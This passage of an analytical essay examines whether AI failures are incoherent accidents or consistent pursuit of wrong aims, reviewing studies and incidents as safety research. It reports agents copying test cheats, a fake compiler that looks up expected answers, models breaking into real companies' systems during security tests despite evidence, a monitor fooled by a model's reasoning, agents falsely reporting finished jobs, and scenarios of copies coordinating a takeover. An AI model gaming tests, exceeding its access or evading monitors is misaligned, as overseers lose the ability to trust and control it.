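If cheating is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, these rates give an error-incoherence of at most 0.06 when the model can see the accepted cheat and at most 0.96 when it can't. The true values could be lower if the model cheated more on some problems than on others. The same trained model can therefore appear incoherent or appear to cheat consistently, depending on one entry in a file, which makes it hard to treat error-incoherence as a fixed property of a model.

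Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat might give agents a method they hadn't thought of, or it might signal that cheating is allowed. The evidence for the second is stronger. Showing lone agents an unlabeled working cheat raised their cheating only from 7% to 20%, whereas telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised it to 44%, even with no cheat to copy. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The cheating agents also wrote their own code instead of reusing their teammate's, so they pursued the same aim with different code.

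Misunderstanding can't fully explain why these agents cheated. Some may have misunderstood what the people in charge wanted, since the instructions forbade cheating but the record included cases where it succeeded. But even when the record included a note that the test was faulty, 81% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents still broke the rule to make it pass, down from 95%.

The aim was less stable across contexts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. The tendency to cheat seems to have depended mainly on the text in the model's context.

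Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

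These experiments are good evidence of contagion because most of them changed one feature of the record at a time. They are weaker evidence of how often it would happen in practice, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Contagion also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an article in The Next Web, describes a cheat that nobody planted. One of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, without changing its wording. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. The cheat spread within 27 minutes, though about a quarter of the agents objected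 to it.

Contagion is harder to establish outside experiments. In a 2026 OpenAI incident, agents exchanged exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The exchanges may therefore have reinforced an aim the agents already had.

A shared record matters for the hot mess debate because it can turn scattered errors into systematic ones. If twenty agents repair the login page separately, one may cheat, and comparing the results will expose it. If the next twenty all read a log that marks this cheat as accepted, Vaid's rates suggest that about nineteen of them will cheat too, and a vote among them would favour the cheat.

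### Organisations that go wrong without a shared aim

A group of agents can also fail in a predictable direction even when no member is aiming for that result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a goal such as raising a bank's profits. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

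Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, as scored against the model's published behaviour guidelines or by harmful outcomes such as missed sepsis cases. Single agents refused some consultancy jobs, which earned them perfect ethics scores, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

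The transcripts suggest that the division of labour was to blame. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical limits tended to get lost unless someone wrote them into a task. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and later left those agents off the mailing list. In the software team, an agent that had built a balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without mentioning that the plan conflicted with its own work.

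Poor coordination caused the harm, which makes it closer to what Sohl-Dickstein meant by a "hot mess" in 2023 than to a deliberate aim. But if the same harm recurs across runs, the formula counts it as bias, and an outsider might well infer that the organisation wanted it. These organisations were still effective and harmful despite the incoherence between their members, because every member was working towards the client's goal.

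The effect varies by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1, but stayed the same size in the news task. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.

### When the task is assigned but the belief is wrong

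Anthropic ran its simulated cyberattack as part of an investigation, published in September 2026, into four real incidents. In those incidents, its models were taking security tests in which they had to find hidden text on a target computer. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them, and they broke into real companies' systems. One incident consisted of four separate runs of the same test, and in each run the model mistook the same real company for the fictional target.

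Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and the models did not try to hide what they had done. One model tried eight times to give up on the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The models' error was to discount evidence that the systems were real, or that the models had no permission to attack them.

If this was an honest mistake, in which the agent had the right goal but a false belief, the agent should stop when somebody corrects the belief. Anthropic tested this by replaying transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the most serious incident, more likely to acknowledge that it was real, but barely changed what the model did. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and in 22% of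 those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

The belief also seems to have been convenient. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. Its answers to follow-up questions also contradicted one another. Because the model acted steadily while describing its situation inconsistently, asking it repeatedly about its beliefs would have been a poor way to measure how purposefully it was acting.

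Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

These incidents are closer to the consistent pursuit of a wrong aim than to incoherence, provided the aim is described narrowly. The models were trying to finish the assigned task, and gave too little weight to limits that a careful person would have observed without being told. They kept at it for between 10 and 34 hours, so they were far more coherent within a run than a distracted agent would be. But nothing suggests that they were seeking power or would have pursued the same end outside the exercise.

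Part of this persistence came from what the model had already done in the run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the harmful step, it stopped in only 40%. Its recent activity had more influence than the reminder, much as an agent's history did in some of the goal drift experiments.

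Chance also played a role in how one incident ended. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it normally continued the attack.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models were right when they said the setting was simulated. The comparison between models is more useful and shows that a strong tendency in one model need not persist in its successors.

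### Whether longer tasks produce more of it

Few studies have directly measured whether purposeful misconduct becomes more frequent as tasks lengthen. The most extensive is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, so *SpecBench* treats a lower score on the hidden ones as a measure of reward hacking.

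The gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

Some of these failures were clearly deliberate in effect. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the expected answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly built each part of a database and couldn't get the parts to work together would show the same gap. Combining features also gets harder as a program grows, so the trend could reflect more cheating, more honest failure, or both.

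Thaman measured forbidden shortcuts directly, in chains of one to seven tasks. The shortcuts became more common as the chains grew longer, with a jump at five tasks. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all 13 models, so a few episodes could have produced the jump. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 software tasks that take agents many hours and found at least one attempt to cheat on 15 of them. Some attempts took more than 30 steps, though none earned a reward. The audit had no matching set of short tasks, so it can't show whether cheating changes with task length.

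Longer tasks also give agents more opportunities to cheat. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of starting to cheat at each step. It will cheat at least once in 2% of one-step tasks, 10% of five-step tasks and 64% of fifty-step tasks. Its error-incoherence for cheating falls from 0.98 on one-step tasks to 0.36 on fifty-step tasks because a larger share of runs include cheating, even though the chance per step stays the same. If the agent keeps using a cheat once it has found one, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the long runs will also contain more cheating.

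This would be the opposite of the trend Hägele and colleagues found, but both could be true. Their coding measure counts a cheat that passes the tests as a success, so it would miss a rise in such cheats. To find out, researchers would need to run the same tasks at several lengths, many times each, and record both honest mistakes and cheats.

### Which failures get reported

Purposeful failures are more likely to become known than aimless ones. A model that breaks into a company makes the news, while one that installs and removes the same library until its budget runs out usually doesn't. Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have had internet access, and the fourth among transcripts that this scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, which also began with signs of internet access, found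 no others as serious. These searches were sensible ways to look for break-ins, but they can't show what proportion of all failures were purposeful because they would miss nearly every agent that had failed aimlessly.

Experiments can have the same imbalance built in. Vaid counted only cheating, so an agent that misunderstood the problem and wrote useless code counted as following the rule. Lynch and colleagues gave models a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, then counted the cases of blackmail. Such designs can show that a model will pursue an unintended aim in particular conditions, but not that its failures usually take this form.

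Studies that look at a wider range of failures find many incoherent ones. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of live agents misbehave. Some agents got stuck in loops, wasted resources or reported that they had finished jobs they hadn't. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret without checking that the secret was gone. These cases aren't a fair sample either, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and, as they point out, one example is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. The runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated are closer to an ordinary sample, and the most common mistakes in those runs were invalid actions.

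Selection can also hide purposeful failures, especially when an agent gives a plausible reason for its actions. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

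## What the findings mean for arguments about catastrophe

Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that the failures of advanced AI will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the catastrophe argument is somewhat weaker, because it depends on an agent that pursues one aim through a long series of actions. They therefore want researchers to focus relatively more on reward hacking and goal misspecification, and less on constraining a perfect optimizer. In the paper's ethics statement, they also recommend more work on preventing unpredictable accidents.

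The inference has a large exception for models that pursue badly chosen goals their developers did train for. Hägele and colleagues say in their blog post that this remains a problem, and they contrast accidents only with the coherent pursuit of goals "that were not trained for". The catastrophe argument covers both kinds of goal, since it requires only an aim that differs from what the developers wanted.

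The comparison with industrial accidents is also rather loose. The paper treats an accident as a failure that another attempt would probably not repeat, but many real accidents have causes that persist from one attempt to the next. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket stiffened in the cold, and another launch on an equally cold morning might well have ended the same way. Under the paper's formula, much of that risk would count as bias, even though nobody at NASA wanted to lose the shuttle.

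### The two parts of the bias

Bias can come from the model or from the objective people trained it on. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been there during training. The objective was correct, but the agent didn't follow it. By contrast, if developers reward the agent that games the login test for passing tests, it is doing what they trained it to do, and the mistake is in the reward.

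The two agents illustrate the "mesa" and "spec" parts into which Hägele and colleagues divide the bias. With the squared-error form, the total error is

$$\text{error} = (\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}})^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Better training can shrink the mesa part and the variance but not the spec part, because following a bad objective more faithfully brings a model no closer to what people wanted. The team therefore worries that misspecification could come to account for most of the error.

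The training objective matters a great deal. Suppose developers train two models on the same flawed objective, and the stronger model is ten times closer to it than the weaker one and has far less variance.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa bias | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Spec bias | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Error-incoherence against the training objective | 0.74 | 0.92 |
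| Error-incoherence against what people wanted | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The stronger model looks more incoherent when measured against its training objective, but the same behaviour is a fairly consistent pursuit of the wrong thing when measured against what people wanted. The team considered its own tasks well specified, so its measurements resemble the case in the fourth row of the table and can't show what would happen in the fifth.

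The paper finds mostly inconsistent errors, but it recommends more research on reward hacking, which produces consistent ones. The reasoning is that if models rarely acquire goals of their own, most of the wrong goals that remain will be ones developers rewarded by mistake. But the experiments only weakly support that premise, because they couldn't separate errors caused by acquired goals from errors caused by ignorance. A stronger reason to study reward hacking is that researchers have seen agents cheat consistently when their tests allowed it.

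### Whether inconsistent errors count against a wrong goal

David Johnston argued in a comment under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a competent system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, which also gives the ratio some relevance. The agent in the coin game, for example, kept running to the right. An AI with roughly the right objective may instead get confused in unfamiliar situations, so its errors may depend on chance or irrelevant details. Mostly inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence for confusion and against a competent system with a wrong goal, though Johnston considered this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

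RobertM's objection that a schemer under test would show only its ordinary mistakes applies here too. He also said he had never thought a misaligned superintelligence that doesn't scheme was very likely, so evidence against that possibility changes his overall estimate very little. The same evidence should noticeably reassure someone who had considered it the main danger.

Some made-up probabilities show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model competently pursues a wrong aim and an 80% chance that it is merely confused. A confused model would show mostly inconsistent errors in 90% of cases, and a model that openly pursued a wrong aim would do so in 20%. If the researcher then finds mostly inconsistent errors, the estimate that the model has a wrong aim should fall from 20% to about 5%. If half of the models with wrong aims would hide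 them during the test and make the same mistakes as a confused model, the estimate should fall only to about 13%. If all of them would, it should stay at 20%.

However, hiding an aim may make a system worse at some tasks. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a mind could be built. A cleanly goal-directed system keeps its goal separate from its general ability to pursue goals, so the goal could be replaced without affecting the system's skills. In a messy system, goals, beliefs, habits and skills are tangled together. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He would probably do the job worse than someone who enjoys it, however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way. A messy schemer might similarly do worse on some tasks, and that shortfall could show up as bias. This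 is only a modest safeguard, because Carlsmith also points out that spies can work well for governments they despise.

Scheming may demand more coherence than other kinds of misbehaviour. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will help it gain power, and it has to be ready to stop when an opportunity comes. A model that behaves well out of many separate habits isn't scheming. Strong evidence of incoherence within runs or across contexts would therefore count against scheming in particular. The benchmark results don't provide such evidence, because they compare only how separate attempts end.

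Training for long tasks might not supply this kind of coherence either. In a LessWrong discussion, a researcher who trains models to keep secrets guessed that people would usually be able to get the secrets out of them, and saw no reason why smarter models would keep them much better. Companies have much more commercial reason to build agents that stay on a task for weeks than agents that can conceal a plan from someone who can question them in any way. If the researcher is right, a system could be competent at long projects but poor at scheming.

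### How much coherence a catastrophe needs

The 2023 post argued that intelligent machines are unlikely to be supercoherent. Many critics replied that an AI could do terrible harm without being supercoherent. The pseudonymous essayist gwern made this point by rewriting the post from the viewpoint of an amoeba. People are far less coherent than amoebas, whose few possible actions nearly all serve survival, so by the post's reasoning amoebas should have little to fear from people. Yet people kill vast numbers of them by pouring bleach down drains, usually without thinking about them. The US Congress, which the survey's raters placed near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey.

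Gwern thinks an argument from incoherence must include how fast coherence falls as power grows. A small loss of coherence would matter little if it came with a thousandfold gain in power. Estimates of an agent's power may also already reflect that loss, since people usually base them on what the agent manages to do, and any incoherence would affect that.

The amoeba comparison is persuasive when the gap in power is very large. An amoeba can't notice a plan, warn other amoebas or cut off the supply of bleach. People facing an AI only somewhat more capable than themselves could do the equivalent of all three, and an AI that kept losing track of its plan would give them time. So how coherent an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on how much more capable it is than people.

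Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had already proposed that an agent's effective capability roughly equals its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, effective capability still rises from 8 to 30. He thought researchers should settle the question by measuring effective capability directly. One commenter argued that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold despite his objection if readers replace "intelligence" with "effective capability", because developers select for effective capability when they build useful systems.

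Multiplication suits work in which partial efforts add up. A company that wastes 70% of its effort can still outsell a smaller rival with the other 30%. Multiplication suits a seizure of power less well, because many of the steps are useless without the later ones. If a plan has 50 stages and an agent has a 99% chance of sticking to it at each, the agent will get through all of them about 60% of the time. At 90%, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A modest drop in the chance of sticking to the plan at each stage can therefore ruin a long plan, even if it barely affects everyday performance.

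That calculation assumes that one lapse ends the plan, which is often too strict. An agent that keeps its plan in a file can reread it and resume. Its success then depends on how often it returns to the plan and whether anybody notices the plan in the meantime. The length of tasks that agents complete has grown rapidly, which suggests that they are getting better at staying on course or returning to it, at least on tasks they are given.

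Lauro Langosco, another critic of the 2023 post, suggested dropping the contrast between coherence and mess and asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings. People are a mess, yet they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never appear if nobody were trying to make them. A system with that much influence is dangerous if people can't choose the outcomes it produces, even if its objectives are numerous, complicated and hard to describe. Langosco also expects sufficiently capable systems to stop making mistakes that people could exploit, such as failing to notice that a programmer can shut them down, even if they continue to make other kinds.

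Influence is a better guide to the scale of possible harm than a survey rating of coherence. But it doesn't show whether that influence will keep pushing in one direction after people begin to resist, which is partly what the hot mess debate was about. A hurricane, for example, has enormous influence but doesn't change course to get around a sea wall.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses the term "pseudo-agent" for systems between the hurricane and the perfect optimizer, which push towards a goal without fully maximising it. Every real agent is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximisation would take too much computation. Towards the weaker end of the range, she imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as a rule to move north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways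 to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

Grace thinks businesses may prefer weakly goal-directed systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unexpected ways. If strong optimizers tend to cause trouble when their goals are slightly off, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones. Such an AI could plan strategy for a supermarket chain without trying to take over the world for it. The argument is weaker for harms to other people, since customers have less reason to pay to avoid them, and Grace accepts that the market will probably produce more goal-directedness than is good for society.

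She doesn't say how much goal-directedness a disaster would require, though she thinks the question has a factual answer that nobody has found. She places humans some way short of the perfect optimizer, but close enough to be alarming.

Carlsmith also treats people as evidence that a messy mind can seek power. People often act on habit or impulse, such as when they grab a cookie, but they can also make and carry out plans for unfamiliar goals. He expects advanced AIs to rely partly on rules of thumb too, because these are fast and often work better than explicit reasoning in familiar settings. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts could fail in another market.

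In a separate essay, Carlsmith lists what an AI would need in order to seek power in the way the argument describes. It must be able to plan, its behaviour "in this specific case" must come from planning, and it must be steady enough to carry out the plan. It must also consider seizing power as an option, care at least a little about some outcome in the world, and look far enough ahead to use the power. These conditions are much weaker than supercoherence. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of them, and that companies are working towards most of the rest because a good artificial employee would need them too.

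He is less sure about a further condition, that seizing power has to look worthwhile to the AI overall. He compares the AI with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has an even chance of failing. She will also consider how much she likes her job, whether she minds lying, and what happens if the police catch her. An incoherent agent has another reason to hold back, because it can't count on finishing what it starts. This reason fades if the agent becomes so powerful that almost any attempt would succeed, so incoherence offers the most protection while AI systems are still roughly a match for people.

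### One purposeful run, or five that have to cooperate

Whether inconsistency between runs makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how many harmful runs it takes to cause one. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times, and in each run the agent independently has a 1% chance of settling on a harmful aim and pursuing it steadily to the end. The company should expect about 100 such runs, and the actual number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Because only 1% of runs fail this way, the failure's error-incoherence is 0.99, close to the maximum. If a single run can cause the catastrophe, that high value is no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely.

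The risk in this case depends on how often harmful runs occur and how often people stop them. If each of the 100 harmful runs has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one will. Cutting the rate of harmful runs to one in 10,000 would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, although error-incoherence would rise slightly.

Scattered attempts do at least give a company warning. An agent that turns harmful at random doesn't wait for a good opportunity, so most of its attempts will probably fail, and some will be obvious. If the company has an even chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that it misses all of the first ten is less than 1 in 1,000. A schemer that acts only when it expects to succeed gives no such warning. But the warning doesn't help if the company treats each detected attempt as a fluke and keeps running the agent.

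The arithmetic changes completely if the plan needs several runs to cooperate. Suppose it requires five particular copies of the agent, perhaps because one controls a server, another reviews its work and three more watch for intruders. Each has an independent 1% chance of adopting the harmful aim. The chance that all five do is

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. Even if the company operated 2,000 separate teams of five, the chance that any of them would consist entirely of harmful copies would be one in five million. Inconsistency between runs is excellent protection here.

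But that figure depends on the copies being independent, and copies of one model have a lot in common. They share the same network and often the same instructions, files and software updates. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, some shared influence gives every copy a 90% chance of adopting the harmful aim, while on other days the chance is about 0.9%. Averaged over all days, each copy still has a 1% chance. Yet the chance that all five adopt the aim on a given day is now

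$$0.001 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.0006,$$

or about one in 1,700, nearly six million times higher than before. A test that runs one copy at a time on randomly chosen days would find the same 1% rate in both cases.

Contact between the copies can also spread the aim. The chance that at least one of five independent copies starts with the aim is about 5%. If the other four then adopt it as readily as Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat, all five will share the aim about 4% of the time. The 4% is only an illustration, because copying a cheat on a programming problem is a much smaller step than joining a plot.

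Contact also matters because it could let harmful copies find one another. The chance of five copies chosen in advance all being harmful is one in ten billion. If any five would do, the 10,000 runs already contain about 100 harmful ones, and five of them would only have to find one another without alerting anyone. A company can make that harder by limiting shared records and by giving related jobs to different models.

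The copies may not even need the same final aim. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI could start every session with a different goal and still discover each time that money, access and freedom from interference would help, so it would pursue power in every run. Another commenter replied that developers would still have a good defence. If an AI takes its goals from each session's instructions, developers can tell it that certain limits override the task, and a more capable AI should understand those limits better.

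Copies that pursue the same means also won't necessarily cooperate. Two copies that both seek control of a server for different purposes are rivals unless they can reach an agreement. The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for the first worked case, in which one run is enough, because each run becomes dangerous on its own. It explains less well how five copies would come to work together.

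### Aims that appear only in high-stakes work

Carlsmith's condition about "this specific case" leaves open a possibility that ordinary testing would miss. A model could be erratic in conversation, exams and small programming jobs, yet steadily pursue one aim whenever it spends days running important systems with little supervision. Though inconsistent across contexts, it could still be coherent enough to cause a catastrophe, because its behavior elsewhere doesn't affect whether it completes its plan in that setting.

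Ordinary training could produce such a pattern. Developers train agents on long projects by rewarding results, and Redwood Research expects this kind of reinforcement learning to make serious misalignment more likely. Agents could learn a habit of gaining access and removing obstacles that shows up on long projects but not on short questions. The evidence on cheating and on stated preferences suggests that a model's apparent aims can change with the setting.

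There is also a reason to doubt it. Developers can't train a model on many real opportunities to seize power, so its behaviour there would have to carry over from other tasks. If the model is made largely of local habits, that behaviour may carry over badly. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a model which looks goal-directed in training will pursue any coherent goal outside it. In a truly new situation, a model might become more confused instead of more purposeful.

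Averages over benchmarks can't settle arguments about catastrophe. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of a million ordinary runs, with an error-incoherence of 0.80. Now add 1,000 runs in which it controls important systems and pursues the same wrong aim every time. If the average gives an attempt to seize a data centre the same weight as a wrong answer in chemistry, the overall error-incoherence drops only to 0.79. Most benchmarks wouldn't show even this small drop, because they contain no runs like the 1,000 added here.

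Records of past use have the same gap. Redwood Research says that people limit what AIs can do and check their work most carefully where mistakes would be serious, and it expects those limits to loosen as AIs improve. Redwood's author guesses that if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for an AI that speeds up AI research threefold, about 5% for one that speeds it up tenfold, and 25% for one barely able to automate it completely. By this one person's rough estimates, little of the expected danger lies in the conditions under which most measurements take place.

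Developers have begun to treat such situations separately. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, whose first threat model for autonomous AI is misalignment in high-stakes settings. To test for it directly, researchers would have to run agents in realistic versions of those settings a great many times. Even after 30,000 runs with no harmful ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful runs is below about one in 10,000. The result would also hold only if the agents behaved as they would in the real setting, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently.

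### Accidents as a route to catastrophe

The first version of the blog post said that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* dismissed the passage as slop, and the revised version omits it. The point is still correct, because accidents can be catastrophic even if finding that failures are mostly accidental would remove one explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

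More powerful AI systems can do more damage by accident. gwern compared this to insurance. If a company insures 10,000 similar and independent risks instead of 100, its losses typically differ from the expected total by, say, 1% instead of 10%, but the difference in money is ten times larger. Errors by powerful AI systems might likewise cancel out on average while the worst of them become more destructive.

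Most accidents do only local harm. Suppose AI systems run 1,000 dangerous sites, such as chemical plants and dams, and each has one chance in 10,000 per year of a disastrous mistake. The chance of at least one disaster in any given year is then nearly 10%. A disaster would be terrible for the people nearby but would not threaten humanity, and the chance of ten independent disasters in the same year is negligible.

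The danger is greater if all the sites run the same model. A faulty update could make every copy misread the same sensor on the same night. If the chance of this were one in 10,000 per year, each site would be as safe on average as before, but all 1,000 disasters would happen at once. The five linked copies posed the same problem, but here a shared mistake is enough to cause it, even if the copies have no aim. Redundancy, the standard remedy for industrial accidents, works poorly against such a fault if the backup runs the same model.

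Other accidents could spread without further action by the agent. An agent that mislabels a sample could release a dangerous virus from a laboratory, and one that misreads radar data could report a missile attack that isn't happening. Infection or human retaliation would then spread the harm, so the agent would not have to stay coherent after its first mistake. In a footnote to his 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein listed a world war fought with AI-guided weapons of mass destruction among several dangers he considered at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. He later described losing control of a collection of hot messes as a worryingly plausible scenario.

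After an accident, no agent is working to prevent recovery, so people could shut down the faulty model, restore the old software and repair what remained, as long as they still had the means to do so. That advantage shrinks if accidents and purposeful failures happen together. Among 10,000 runs, a confused agent might switch off a monitoring system by mistake while one of the 100 harmful runs is in progress. The harmful agent could then succeed with a much shorter plan, because it wouldn't have to disable the monitoring itself.
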